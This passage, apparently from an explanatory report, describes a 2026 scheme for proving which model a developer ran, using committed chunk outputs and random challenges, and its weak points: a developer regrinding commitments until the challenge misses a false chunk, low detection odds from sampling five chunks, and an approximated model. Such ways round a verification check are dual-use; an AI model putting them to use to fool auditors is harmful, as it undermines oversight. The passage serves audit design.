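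A developer could instead prove that it ran a particular model without showing anyone the weights. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divide the model's calculation into chunks and have the developer commit to the values that pass between them. A random challenge then picks some of the chunks, and the developer has to prove that it calculated those correctly. For the model Llama-2-70B, they proved five of 163 chunks in about 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds.

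The challenge needs the same protection as the seed for a constraint. If it depends only on the developer's commitments, the developer can keep changing them until the challenge misses a false chunk. With the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore call for an independent service that registers one set of commitments per request before the challenge exists. The challenge can then come from a named beacon pulse.

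Even with an honest challenge, five chunks are a small sample. The first and last chunks are always included and the other three are random, so a single false chunk in between has less than a 2% chance of being chosen. The proof also covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token. In tests, this version agreed with the original on the next token about 85% of the time. An auditor of a closed model can therefore get some evidence about which model produced an answer, but much less than someone who can rerun the model.
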